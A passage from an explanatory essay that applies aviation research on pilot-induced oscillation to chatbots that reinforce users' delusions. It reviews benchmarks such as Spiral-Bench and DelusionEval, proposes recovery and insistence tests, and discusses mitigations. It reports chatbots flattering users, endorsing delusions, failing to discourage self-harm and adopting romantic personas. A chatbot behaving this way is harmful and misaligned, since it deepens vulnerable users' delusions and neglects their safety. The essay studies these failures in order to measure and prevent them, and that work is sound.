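The trial did not measure sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether memory makes chatbots more agreeable. It is also weak evidence about emotional spirals. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the researchers saw the model escalate the emotional content of some conversations, and they changed its instructions for every group to prevent this. The main trial therefore tested memory in a chatbot that already had a safeguard against amplification. It also lasted only five days, while some users have drifted into delusions over weeks.

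### A change of gain or a new loop?

Memory creates a loop between conversations, which Mehta and colleagues' estimates leave out. What the user says today goes into the summary, which affects tomorrow's replies, and those replies affect what the user says next.

If this loop is reinforcing, its stability depends on the share of a belief's rise that memory restores, not on the one-day delay. Suppose a belief that has risen during a conversation normally falls halfway back to its usual level by the next day. If memory restores another 30 percent of the rise, the belief falls by only 20 percent a day and takes about three days to fall by half instead of one. If memory restores more than 50 percent, the belief grows from day to day. Nobody has measured this share. The increase in personal details suggests one way the loop could strengthen, because a user who shares more gives the memory more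 to bring back.

Memory can also change the gain of the faster loop inside each conversation. If the summary records that a user likes encouragement or has made an important discovery, the chatbot may respond more strongly from the user's first message. The X-15 also had one loop that steered the aircraft and another that adjusted the first loop's gain. Its gain changer measured how close the aircraft was to instability, though other signals could mislead it. A conversation summary contains no such measurement unless someone designs it in. If the conversation was delusional, the summary may carry the delusion into later conversations as a fact about the user.

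Starting a new chat therefore helps less when memory is on. It clears the chatbot's earlier messages from the context window, but the summary can bring back some of their influence.

With style, memory could cause overcorrection instead. Suppose a user finds the replies too long. The software stores a preference for short replies, and the user, who may not know this, also starts asking for brevity in every message. Because both correct the same error, the replies become too short. The user can see this and stop asking, but the software may store the user's next correction too.

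Retraining is a slow feedback loop between the developer and its users as a whole. A single user has almost no influence on it, so for them an update is an outside change in the chatbot's gain. The YF-22's pilot faced something similar when raising the landing gear made the stick much more sensitive.

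## Can a chatbot be tested the way aircraft are?

Chatbot testers can borrow some of aviation's methods, but not its main measurements, because those measure lag, which doesn't cause delusional spirals. Aviation's practice of making the pilot's task harder until a hidden weakness shows up is more useful. Current chatbot tests mostly count how often a chatbot writes something harmful, which doesn't show how close a conversation is to becoming unstable.

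### What a test has to do

The National Research Council expects three things of any criterion for pilot-induced oscillation (PIO). It should be valid, meaning that it reflects the real cause, a pilot making urgent and precise corrections, and covers the vast majority of known cases. It should be selective, distinguishing sharply between aircraft that are prone to severe oscillations and aircraft that aren't. It should also be readily applicable, so that engineers can calculate it from numbers they already have or can easily measure.

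A criterion can do well on one of these demands and badly on another. A criterion that failed every aircraft would never miss a dangerous one, but it would not help anyone choose between designs. In 1997 the Council concluded that no single criterion met all three.

### Bandwidth and phase delay

Two of the most widely used measures come from an aircraft's *frequency response*. To measure it, a pilot or computer moves the stick smoothly back and forth, slowly at first and then faster. At each frequency, engineers record how far the nose swings for a given stick movement and how many degrees the swing lags behind the stick. At higher frequencies, the nose usually swings less and lags more.

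An oscillation can sustain itself when the lag around the whole loop reaches 180 degrees. In a well-designed aircraft, *bandwidth* is the frequency at which the aircraft's own lag reaches 135 degrees. The remaining 45 degrees are called the *phase margin*.

The 45-degree margin has to cover any lag the pilot adds. At a bandwidth of 2.6 radians per second, 45 degrees is 0.3 seconds, slightly more than a pilot's own delay of about 0.2 seconds. The margin also leaves room for a higher gain, meaning larger stick movements for the same error. In an idealised aircraft, where the stick sets how fast the nose moves after a fixed delay, doubling the frequency raises the lag from 135 to 180 degrees and halves the response. A pilot who added no delay could therefore double the gain before the oscillation sustained itself.

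Bandwidth doesn't show what happens when the pilot pushes past it. If the lag builds up slowly at higher frequencies, the aircraft gets gradually harder to control as the pilot's gain rises. If it builds up quickly, a small rise in gain can change the handling drastically. *Phase delay* measures this build-up. Engineers find the frequency where the lag is 180 degrees, double it, and see how much the lag has grown:

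phase delay = extra lag in radians / (2 × frequency at 180 degrees)

For example, an idealised aircraft with a delay of 0.2 seconds has a lag of 180 degrees at 7.85 radians per second and 270 degrees at 15.7 radians per second. The extra 90 degrees is 1.57 radians, and dividing that by 15.7 radians per second gives a phase delay of 0.10 seconds.

| Aircraft's delay | Bandwidth (radians per second) | Frequency at 180 degrees (radians per second) | Phase delay |
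|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 seconds | 5.24 | 10.5 | 0.075 seconds |
| 0.20 seconds | 3.93 | 7.85 | 0.10 seconds |
| 0.30 seconds | 2.62 | 5.23 | 0.15 seconds |
| 0.40 seconds | 1.96 | 3.92 | 0.20 seconds |

For landing, the National Research Council considers an aircraft resistant to PIO if its bandwidth is between 1 and 6 radians per second and its phase delay is at most 0.15 seconds. The idealised aircraft reaches the phase delay limit with a delay of 0.30 seconds. Real aircraft have other lags too, so they can exceed it with a shorter delay. The helicopter that oscillated with a delay of 0.19 seconds had a phase delay of 0.17 seconds.

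Whether an aircraft passes or fails can also depend on where engineers measure the pilot's input. In the Boeing 777's roll control, the phase delay was always below 0.14 seconds when they used the position of the control wheel, but between 0.2 and 0.34 seconds when they used the force on the wheel.

### Neal–Smith, Smith–Geddes and rate limiting

The Neal–Smith criterion adds a mathematical model of a pilot to the calculation. Engineers set how tightly this modelled pilot must control the aircraft, then calculate how much the pilot must anticipate and how much the pilot and aircraft together amplify oscillations at the worst frequency. An aircraft rates poorly if either number is high. The original boundaries sort aircraft by general handling, so they don't single out those prone to PIO. The Moscow Aviation Institute drew new boundaries from simulator measurements. With these, the limit for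 the idealised aircraft is a delay of about 0.29 seconds, almost the same as the phase-delay limit for landing.

The Smith–Geddes criterion is simpler. It estimates the frequency of a pilot's corrections from how steeply the aircraft's response falls off at higher frequencies. An aircraft fails if its response lags by 180 degrees or more at the estimated frequency. The idealised aircraft fails at a delay of about 0.34 seconds.

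The Smith–Geddes criterion often predicts pilot-induced oscillations (PIOs) that don't occur. In one set of 51 cases, it predicted that 48 would be susceptible to PIO, but only 17 had one. A pass is more informative than a failure, because it indicates a very low probability of a linear oscillation. But the X-15, the T-38 and the YF-12 all passed and still had PIOs that the linear calculation couldn't capture.

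Rate limiting needs a separate test. Engineers calculate the frequency at which a control surface first reaches its top speed, then look at the aircraft's gain and lag at that frequency. If these fall inside a "forbidden region", drawn mainly from aircraft that had this kind of oscillation, the design is suspect. In 1997 the National Research Council thought the idea was sound, but nobody had yet run the pilot-in-the-loop simulations needed to check its assumptions.

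### What pilots' ratings add

Engineers compare these calculations with pilots' ratings. After a set task, the pilot answers a few questions to arrive at a rating on the Cooper–Harper scale, the ten-point handling scale used in the F-14 and helicopter tests. A rating of 10 means the pilot can't keep control. Ratings of 7 to 9 mean the pilot keeps control but can't do the task adequately with a tolerable workload. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean performance is adequate but the aircraft has deficiencies that warrant improvement, and ratings of 1 to 3 mean the aircraft is satisfactory as it is. The rating therefore reflects the pilot's effort as well as the result.

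A separate six-point scale rates PIO by what the pilot has to do to stop it:

| Rating | What happens | What the pilot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No unwanted motion | Nothing |
| 2 | Unwanted motion during abrupt or tight control | Change technique |
| 3 | Unwanted motion during abrupt or tight control | Accept worse performance |
| 4 | Oscillation during abrupt or tight control | Reduce gain or abandon the task |
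| 5 | Growing oscillation during abrupt or tight control | Release or freeze the stick |
| 6 | Growing oscillation during normal control or after a disturbance | Release or freeze the stick |

Pilots' ratings can show when a calculation is too strict. The Boeing 777's roll results under the Smith–Geddes criterion clustered around the failure line. But in demanding flight tests, including simulated refuelling, the aircraft received a Cooper–Harper rating of 2 and a PIO rating of 1 to 2, where 1 is the best score on both scales.

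### The Boeing 777's hidden fault

A rating is only as reliable as the task used to produce it. On 24 July 1994, a Boeing 777 made the 35th landing of its flight-test programme. As it touched down, panels on the wings called speedbrakes rose automatically, and the nose dropped. The pilot pulled back quickly, the nose came up too far, and the pilot pushed forward. This happened twice more, with each swing taking about 2.5 seconds and the elevators moving at their top speed. It ended when the other pilot intervened and the nose wheel touched the runway. A similar incident happened later that day.

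The National Research Council reports that none of the first five test pilots had trouble landing the aircraft. Presumably, none of them had needed to correct the nose hard enough to expose the fault.

To find the cause, engineers devised an artificial task. After touchdown, the pilot had to aggressively bring the nose to an exact angle and hold it there while the aircraft rolled along the runway. With the normal control software, the task produced a small oscillation and was extremely difficult to do precisely. It was much easier in a backup mode.

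The main difference was that the backup mode lacked an integrator, a part of the software that adds up errors over time. In normal mode, the integrator made the elevator respond too strongly and too late. Engineers cut its gain from 8.0 to 3.0 at touchdown. When pilots repeated the task that had exposed the fault and helped to isolate its cause, they had much better control, which confirmed the fix.

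Boeing's simulator had the same fault all along. The engineers had assumed that a simulator without motion couldn't reproduce the urgency of a real landing, so they had tested landings in it less effectively than they could have. When they later tried the tracking task in the simulator, the fault appeared as higher workload and poorer performance, not as an oscillation that pilots recognised. The National Research Council concluded that a demanding task can replace much of the missing urgency.

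Pilots and others object to artificial test tasks on the grounds that nobody flies that way, and the National Research Council says that testers must show how such a task relates to real oscillations. But ordinary use can fail to reveal a fault, as it did with the 777. Even a careful series of increasingly demanding tests can miss one if it leaves out the last step, as the F-14 tests showed. Similarly, the people who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update before release liked it.

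### Tests with a simulated user

Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, is the best-known attempt to test a chatbot under this kind of pressure. The language model Kimi K2 plays the user in a 20-turn conversation. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the simulated user is an open-minded "seeker" who trusts quickly and is easily influenced.

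The test has 30 opening prompts on subjects such as conspiracies, mania and AI consciousness. GPT-5 grades every reply for nine behaviours, including pushback, sycophancy and delusion reinforcement. In the first results, from summer 2025, GPT-5 scored 87 for safety and DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4, though both models are now old.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* used the same simulated user to check whether such scores describe the product people use. Most tests reach a model through its API, a connection for software developers, whereas most users open an app. The researchers ran 14 prompts on GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the app, producing 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the app, research assistants copied messages back and forth by hand. Two people and GPT-5 graded each reply for eight behaviours, rating the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3.

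GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 differed less, and showed more negative behaviour in the app than through the API. In the app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much negative behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per turn.

In the app, both models referred the user to help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most around turn 4 and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. An average over the conversation would not show this difference, even though help may matter more late in a spiral.

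The results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative as positive behaviour through the API. In October, with the same prompts and model name, the ratio was roughly reversed. A chatbot that passes a test may therefore behave differently a month later, which would be unusual for an aircraft.

### Replaying real conversations

A newer benchmark, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), uses real users' words. It contains 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. The researchers gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and asked for the next reply. They then repeated this at the user's next message, continuing from the original conversation rather than the model's new reply. GPT-5.1 scored the replies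 for 16 behaviours.

The table gives the average share of replies that showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion:

| Source of the replies | Share showing delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% |

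Every model did better than the original conversations, but this doesn't show that every model is safer than the ones those people used. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of those conversations, did much better this time. Moore and colleagues had chosen these stretches of conversation because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so a second attempt by the same model would probably look better. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 on the same test is fairer, and the difference between them is large.

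A model that scores well on delusions can still score badly on harm. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0 percent of the replies that should have done so, compared with 63.2 percent for GPT-5.4. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviours, such as romantic affinity with the user, in 27.0 percent of replies, compared with 13.6 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

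More conversation made some behaviours worse. When the model was given 350 more earlier messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, after allowing for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same kind of behaviour. The length of a conversation therefore seems to matter, as well as what the chatbot has already endorsed. But all the added messages came from people who had spiralled, so the test doesn't show what an equally long neutral conversation would do.

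### Do these tests meet the three demands?

Spiral-Bench has a complete loop, because the simulated user answers whatever the chatbot writes. DelusionEval has real users but no loop, because the model's replies never affect what the user writes next. Even if a model would have talked the user out of the delusion at the second message, at the tenth it still has to reply to a user whom a different chatbot has been encouraging.

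A test with an incomplete loop can still be useful. Engineers also measure an aircraft's bandwidth without a pilot correcting its errors, then use what they know about pilots to predict what will happen with one. DelusionEval does the first step for chatbots, but the second requires a trustworthy model of the user, which is still missing.

Pilot models are based on decades of measurements of real pilots, but nobody has calibrated the simulated user in Spiral-Bench against real conversations. In one conversation from *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, this user called a crisis line, rode in an ambulance and arrived at hospital, apparently while continuing to chat. GPT-5 went along with it. A language model simulating a person in crisis doesn't face the interruptions that a real person would.

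The choice of simulated user can also change which chatbot looks safe. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did well with the paper's simulated users, though the model did poorly on Spiral-Bench. Claude may have been susceptible to one type of character and not to others. If a test used only one type, a developer could improve the score by training against that character's habits, without making the chatbot much safer for other kinds of users.

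A simulated user who agrees with everything would make chatbots look more dangerous than they are, while one who soon loses interest in the delusion would make them look safer. Mehta and colleagues suggest training simulated users on real delusional conversations. That should help, but those conversations include no users who stayed well.

Selectivity is harder to judge. Researchers could calculate it for Smith–Geddes because they knew which of the 51 cases had a PIO. For chatbots, nobody knows how many spirals each model causes per million users. Encouragingly, GPT-4o, which features in many of the known cases, did much worse than GPT-5.4. But two models aren't enough to show where to draw the line between safe and unsafe, and Moore and colleagues warn that a strong score doesn't show that a model is clinically safe.

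These tests do best on ready applicability, since software can run thousands of conversations through an API. But if the app behaves differently from the API, the tests measure a different product from the one people use. The 777's wheel posed a similar problem, because measuring position and measuring force gave different results, but with a chatbot an outsider usually can't see what the app has added. DelusionEval also leaves out memory between conversations, which many chatbots now have.

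### Why frequency response doesn't carry over

A researcher could try to measure a chatbot's frequency response by writing messages that swing between belief and doubt, first slowly and then quickly, but the faster swings would reveal little about delusional spirals. A delusional spiral is a reinforcing loop, which first becomes unstable through steady growth, equivalent to a swing of zero frequency. Its stability therefore depends on how much of a constant push toward belief comes back in the chatbot's replies.

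Frequency-response testing also relies on the output doubling when the input doubles. If a conversation can settle into either of two states, the response depends on the size of the input and on what came before it, so no single curve describes the chatbot. The typical conversation in the delusion logs was also too short for more than a few oscillations.

The method could work for style, where the user corrects towards a target. A tester could alternate between asking for longer and shorter replies, switching every two, four or eight messages, and record how closely the reply length followed the requests and how far it lagged behind them. For delusions, it would be better to introduce a disturbance into the conversation and see whether it fades.

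### A recovery test

Mehta and colleagues argue that tests should check whether a chatbot can recover after writing something harmful, as well as whether it avoids doing so. Recovery is easy to test because a chatbot continues whatever text it receives. A tester can take a conversation about an odd idea and replace one of the chatbot's replies with one that endorses the idea. The tester then continues with neutral messages from the user and counts how often the chatbot endorses the idea again. Running the same conversation without the replacement shows how often the chatbot would have endorsed the idea anyway.

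Averages from the chat logs suggest that a typical chatbot would endorse the delusion in about 7 percent of replies without the insertion. With the insertion, the chance would be about 17 percent in the first reply, 10 percent in the fifth and 8 percent in the tenth. These figures cover only the direct effect of the inserted message, so the tester would have to replace any new endorsements with neutral replies.

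Measuring how the insertion's effect fades takes many runs. About 180 runs with the insertion and 180 without would usually be enough to detect the change in the first reply. Detecting the much smaller change in the fifth reply would take about 1,900 of each. A benchmark with 30 conversations, like Spiral-Bench, is too small to measure the fade.

If the tester leaves the chatbot's new replies in place, each new endorsement can cause others, and the test measures a loop gain. Call this gain G. One endorsement leads directly to G more on average, those lead to G² more, and so on:

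total further endorsements = G / (1 − G)

If one inserted endorsement leads to one further endorsement in total, the loop gain is 0.5. If it leads to nine, the gain is 0.9. This calculation works only for small disturbances and only when the gain is below 1. If the user's messages are scripted and neutral, it covers only the chatbot's influence on itself. Including the user's influence would require a simulated user that behaves like a real one.

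Testers could also use the idea behind the PIO scale and grade a chatbot by what it takes to make it recover. A chatbot that recovers after neutral messages would get the best grade. One that needs a direct question about whether the claim is true would get a lower grade, and one that needs strong evidence against the claim would get a lower grade still. A chatbot that recovers only in a new conversation would get the lowest grade.

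### A more insistent user

The counterpart of the 777's tracking task would be a more insistent user. Chandra and colleagues did something similar in simulation by raising the chatbot's sycophancy in steps. A test of a real chatbot could raise the user's insistence instead, for example by increasing the share of messages that state the delusion as fact.

Mehta and colleagues' averages allow a rough prediction. Suppose the user endorses the delusion in a fixed share of messages, whatever the chatbot replies. The chatbot's own share then settles as follows, and the last column gives the loop gain of its influence on itself at that level:

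| User's share | Chatbot's share | Chatbot's own loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 13% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 18% | 0.59 |
| 30% | 27% | 0.79 |
| 40% | 75% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 83% | 0.57 |

Between 30 and 40 percent, the share of replies in which the chatbot endorses the delusion rises from about a quarter to three-quarters. A test that stopped at 30 percent would find that the chatbot usually doesn't endorse the delusion, much as the F-14 handled well until the last few feet. The loop gain doubles before the jump, which gives some warning. It falls again afterwards because the chatbot is already endorsing the delusion most of the time, so a low gain alone doesn't show that a conversation is healthy.

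The real change would be more gradual than in the table, because endorsements come in clusters rather than at a steady rate. Where the jump occurs also depends on estimates from nineteen people's logs. Nobody has run this test on a current chatbot, which might have no jump.

The type of pressure could matter as well as the amount. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* tests models on multiple-choice questions with three kinds of pressure: expressing doubt, appealing to authority and suggesting a wrong answer. It also checks whether a model accepts correct suggestions. A test for delusions needs a similar check, with an insistent user who is sometimes right, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by refusing to agree with anyone.

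### How much margin is left?

A tester could find the margin by inserting longer and longer runs of false endorsements until the chatbot no longer recovers. By the same kind of rough calculation, the average chatbot from the logs, after a run of ten, would have a 77 percent chance of endorsing the delusion in its next reply. If the user then sent only neutral messages, that chance would fall to about 49 percent by the tenth reply and 22 percent by the twentieth. This chatbot recovers, but far more slowly than one would expect from the 2.5-turn half-life of a single message's effect.

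A chatbot more strongly influenced by its own earlier replies might not recover. If that influence were one standard deviation above average, two or three endorsements in a row would be enough to make it keep endorsing the delusion in about 90 percent of its replies, even with a neutral user. The effect of a single endorsement would still fade, so testers need to try larger disturbances even if the chatbot recovers from a small one.

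Testers can also look for slower recovery, a sign that a loop is getting closer to instability. If a new version of a chatbot needed twice as many replies as the old one to recover from the same insertion, that would be concerning even if both eventually recovered.

Loop gain alone could overstate the margin. Strengthening the chatbot's influence on itself by only about 14 percent would be enough to create a second resting state, even though the average loop gain of about 0.47 in the logs seems to leave room for the gain to double. Similarly, in the model of the X-15, a lasting oscillation was possible well below the gain at which steady flight became unstable.

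## Which safeguards from aviation could work in a chatbot?

Of the safeguards aviation suggests, training chatbots to agree less has the best evidence. Limiting how far a chatbot can drift from its normal behaviour also looks promising. Automatic detectors and breaks have obvious parallels in aviation, but there is much less evidence that they would stop a delusional spiral.

Aviation engineers can make an aircraft respond less strongly to the pilot, or limit its response when the pilot demands too much. They can also add software that detects an oscillation and intervenes. Pilots can let go of the stick, and manufacturers can warn them about a known problem. All five measures have a counterpart in chat, though some that work against oscillations do little against a runaway.

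### Lowering the gain

The history of the C-17, a large military transport aircraft, suggests that lowering the gain works but may not be enough. In June 1993, a test crew was landing a C-17 with one hydraulic system not working. The pilot used the rudder to correct for a crosswind, and the wings began to rock. The pilot's attempts to level them became an oscillation with a cycle of about two seconds. About 15 feet above the ground, with the aircraft banked nearly 10 degrees, the co-pilot began making stick movements opposite to the pilot's. After two more cycles the aircraft steadied, and the crew abandoned the landing.

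The National Research Council attributes the oscillation to high gains, which made the software command the ailerons to move faster than they could. Engineers lowered the gain so that the same stick movement produced a smaller aileron command. They also removed unnecessary filters that added lag.

For several years, nobody reported another oscillation. *Design and Validation of Flight Control Law Changes*, by the Boeing engineers Shweyk and Weltz, describes how the problem came back after US combat operations began in October 2001. Some of the incidents happened at night in a war zone, and some aircraft scraped a wing or landed hard. Shweyk and Weltz think the weakness had been there all along and that demanding combat landings exposed it.

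Boeing's second fix lowered the roll gain further. This made the aircraft slightly slower in large rolls, which could be dangerous after a failure, when the pilot may need all the roll control available. The new software therefore restores the full gain if the aircraft rolls much too slowly for the pilot's stick movement.

An adaptive gain can itself cause problems, as it did in the X-15. Boeing's engineers designed theirs so that it can't exceed the old gain, doesn't respond to small shortfalls, and doesn't rise while the pilot is making large stick reversals. The last limit matters because large reversals are typical of an oscillation, when extra gain would do the most harm.

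Three Boeing test pilots tried an early version of the new software in a simulator. In a sample of 38 runs, they noticed a pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) in 11 of 19 with the old software and 4 of 19 with the new. This is fairly good evidence that the change helped, but the engineers had not yet tested it in flight, and the 1993 fix had also seemed sufficient until the landings got harder.

Airbus similarly reduced how strongly the A320 rolled in response to the sidestick. According to the National Research Council, airlines reported no further problems after they made this change and adopted new advice on flap settings. Those reports came less than two years after the incident at Washington, so they are weaker evidence than the C-17's longer record.

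The equivalent for a chatbot is to train it to agree less readily. The best evidence that this is possible comes from the tests that replayed real delusional conversations. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour less than a third as often as the older GPT-4o. The two models differ in many ways, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training against sycophancy. The tests also measured only what the chatbots wrote, not whether users became less deluded.

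A chatbot that agrees less could also become less useful. In the experiment with the small Qwen model, the adjustment that stopped it from abandoning right answers also nearly stopped it from correcting wrong ones. A chatbot might avoid this problem with a version of Boeing's solution, in which it resists changing its answers by default but changes them when the user presents new evidence. Repeating a claim more insistently would not count as evidence, just as large stick reversals don't raise the C-17's gain.

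A chatbot trained to agree less with the user would still tend to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. In the estimates from the chat logs, halving the influence of those replies nearly halved the loop gain, so this tendency deserves as much attention as agreement with the user.

The C-17 also suggests that this safeguard is most likely to fail under unusual conditions. A less sycophantic chatbot could work well for years in ordinary use and then fail with a user who is sleepless, isolated and far more insistent than the people who tested it.

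### A limiter that doesn't fall behind

The Gripen fighter already had software limits on how fast its control surfaces could be told to move. These kept the hydraulics from reaching their own limits, according to *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997). But the software limits added lag too, and could use up much of the aircraft's usual phase margin of 45 degrees.

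The lag occurs because the control surface is still catching up with the old command when the pilot reverses the stick, so for a time it moves opposite to the new command.

Saab's engineers kept the speed limit but removed most of the backlog. The patent *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system* describes the general method, in which software measures the difference between the movement requested and the movement delivered, filters it, and subtracts the result from the command. Klyde and Mitchell report that with Saab's version, the output reverses almost as soon as the pilot does. The filter adds a little delay, and the surface may not move as far as the pilot asked. Saab qualified the system for production aircraft after successful simulations and flight tests.

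A chatbot with the same kind of speed limit could overshoot badly. Suppose its replies are 100 words too long, and it can change their length by at most 20 words per reply. After each reply, the user asks it to correct whatever error remains. If the chatbot adds each request to the ones it hasn't finished, the replies reach the right length after five requests. But it still has 200 words of unfinished cuts, so the replies keep shrinking until they are 80 words too short.

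If the chatbot drops its backlog after every reply, it reaches the right length after the same five requests and stays there. An error of 20 words or fewer causes no trouble in either case because the chatbot can correct it at once. This resembles the cliff that test pilots describe.

Other engineers have avoided the lag in different ways. A US Navy filter reverses a control surface that is moving at top speed in the wrong direction, but the filter was sensitive to noise and could drift off centre. A filter from the German aerospace centre DLR shrinks large, fast commands in advance so that the limiter can keep up with them. Klyde and Mitchell regard all such filters as a "patch" that reduces the effects of a deficiency without removing it.

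A patch may still be worth having ready. In *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters*, Kendall (2008) suggests installing these limiters in a new aircraft before flight testing but leaving them switched off. If an unexpected oscillation appeared, the manufacturer could switch them on and avoid a long delay. A chatbot developer could similarly prepare a stricter version of a new model before release, rather than waiting for the first reports of harm to start work on one.

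### Why a limit can help or harm

A 1997 flight-test project at the US Air Force Test Pilot School showed that the same limit on how fast the elevator moves can improve one aircraft and make another almost unflyable. Three pilots tested different limits in an aircraft whose computers could imitate several others.

One simulated aircraft was naturally stable but rather abrupt. On the ten-point handling scale, where 1 is best, one pilot rated it 4 without a limit and 2 with a limit of 20 degrees per second, because the limit softened the response. Another flew much like the first, but only because a computer constantly corrected an unstable airframe. Every reduction in its limit led to at least one growing oscillation.

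The difference is that the limit mostly slowed abrupt responses to the pilot in the stable aircraft, but in the unstable one it also slowed the corrections that kept the aircraft under control.

Limiting a chatbot's endorsements should help. They are part of a reinforcing loop, where delay doesn't cause instability, so slowing or weakening them doesn't make the conversation less stable. But limiting how quickly the chatbot can disagree would be dangerous, because it would slow the only correction in the conversation.

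Limiting how fast a chatbot moves towards a user's view can slow escalation without stopping it. Suppose that whenever a chatbot supports a belief, the user responds with 10 percent more conviction, and the chatbot then matches the user. The user's conviction doubles in about 7 rounds. If the chatbot moves only a fifth of the way towards the user each time, conviction grows by 2 percent a round and takes 35 rounds to double. It still keeps growing because the chatbot keeps following the user. A limit on how far the chatbot can go would stop its contribution from growing.

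### Limits on style and persona

Some experiments have tried both kinds of limit on chatbots. In *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, Brandt (2025) tested ways to restrain a chatbot that copies its user's style. Brandt used conversations from 162 people who had each chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. He scored the style of each message on eight measures, including formality, sentiment and sentence length, and then calculated how the chatbot's style would have changed under different rules.

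With no restraint, the chatbot copied the user's latest style completely. A "dead-band" rule ignored very small changes. Smoothing blended the user's style with the chatbot's previous one, and a cap restricted how much the style could change in one turn. The table compares the results on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated:

| Rule | Match with the user | Match with the chatbot's previous reply | Match with its normal persona |
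|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 1.000 | 0.542 | 0.079 |
| Dead-band | 0.997 | 0.545 | not given |
| Smoothing and cap | 0.829 | 0.878 | 0.106 |
| Fixed style | 0.079 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Smoothing with a cap made the chatbot much steadier from one reply to the next, though it matched the user a little less closely. The combination also cut sudden changes of formality from about 25 percent of turns to 9 percent. The dead-band made almost no difference.

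The last column matters more for spirals. Smoothing and capping barely brought the chatbot closer to its normal persona, as we would expect, because they limit how fast the style changes. Brandt also describes a "leash" that pulls the style back when it gets too far from the normal persona. The leash limits how far the style can drift, so it is the better model for a safeguard against a runaway.

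The benefits were smaller when real language models wrote the replies. Brandt replayed 25 conversations with GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Sonnet 4. Smoothing with a cap raised steadiness by 0.13 and 0.16 respectively, compared with 0.34 in the calculation, and reduced the match with the user by 0.08 for both models. The users' messages came from old logs, so users couldn't react to the new replies. The study also measured only style, so it didn't test whether a chatbot with a steady tone would still endorse a delusion, which is possible.

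Anthropic's "Assistant Axis" research, published in 2026, limits how far a model's internal activity can move from its usual assistant persona. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations (its patterns of internal activity) that tracks how closely it is behaving like that persona. Models tended to drift away from the persona in emotional conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Delusional spirals often involve the same subjects.

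The researchers then restricted the model's activations whenever they fell outside their normal range along this direction. This roughly halved harmful responses to prompts designed to draw the model out of its persona, with little effect on its abilities. In one example, a simulated user claimed to be awakening an AI's consciousness. The unrestricted model began to encourage the idea, while the restricted one stayed cautious.

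These experiments used open models and did not test whether real users became less deluded. The limit could also miss a chatbot that endorses a delusion while behaving like a normal, helpful assistant, as sycophantic chatbots often do. If developers make the range too narrow, the chatbot may become worse at fiction and role-play.

Any limit on how quickly a chatbot's manner can change should also apply in only one direction. When a user mentions suicide, a chatbot may need to go from playful to serious in a single reply, and a limit that applied in both directions would hinder that.

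### Detecting an oscillation in flight

The Space Shuttle's designers added a filter that reduced the pilot's gain when it detected the start of an oscillation. After the pilot-induced oscillation on the last landing test of the *Enterprise* in 1977, NASA wanted some protection without redesigning the whole control system. *Active Control Technology Experience With the Space Shuttle in the Landing Regime* (Powers, 1984) explains how the filter worked.

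The filter estimated the frequency of the pilot's stick movements by dividing the stick's typical speed by the typical size of its movements. For example, a stick that swings 5 degrees either way with a top speed of 17.5 degrees per second oscillates at 3.5 radians per second. *Design of a Nonlinear Adaptive Filter* (Smith and Edwards, 1980) gives about this frequency for the 1977 oscillation in pitch.

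The estimate took 2 to 3 seconds, which is one to two cycles of such an oscillation. As the frequency rose, the filter made the aircraft respond less to large stick movements. NASA adjusted the timing so that the gain changed too fast for pilots to compensate, but gradually enough that they didn't notice.

Tests in an aircraft that imitated the Shuttle showed that the filter reduced the tendency to oscillate in demanding landings. Powers says it did not significantly improve the Shuttle's handling but did provide some protection from large oscillations near the ground.

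Klyde and Mitchell found no published reports of further Shuttle PIOs in pitch, but this is weak evidence for the filter because NASA made several other changes at about the same time. Pilots no longer had to touch down at a fixed point on the runway, which made the landing easier. NASA also doubled the force needed to move the stick and made the aircraft slightly less sensitive. It removed the filter after other changes to the control software.

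A newer detector, the Real-time Oscillation Verifier (ROVER), looks for several signs at once. For the C-17, engineers set it to report a PIO when all of these conditions were met:

- The aircraft's roll rate varied by at least 12 degrees per second.
- The stick moved through at least half its range.
- The frequency was between 1 and 8 radians per second.
- The stick and the roll rate were at least 75 degrees out of step.

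Shweyk and Weltz compared ROVER with the pilots' reports in the 38 simulator runs. It detected 9 of the 15 oscillations the pilots noticed and raised 3 false alarms in the other 23 runs. The engineers had set its thresholds using large oscillations from real flights, so it may have missed smaller ones.

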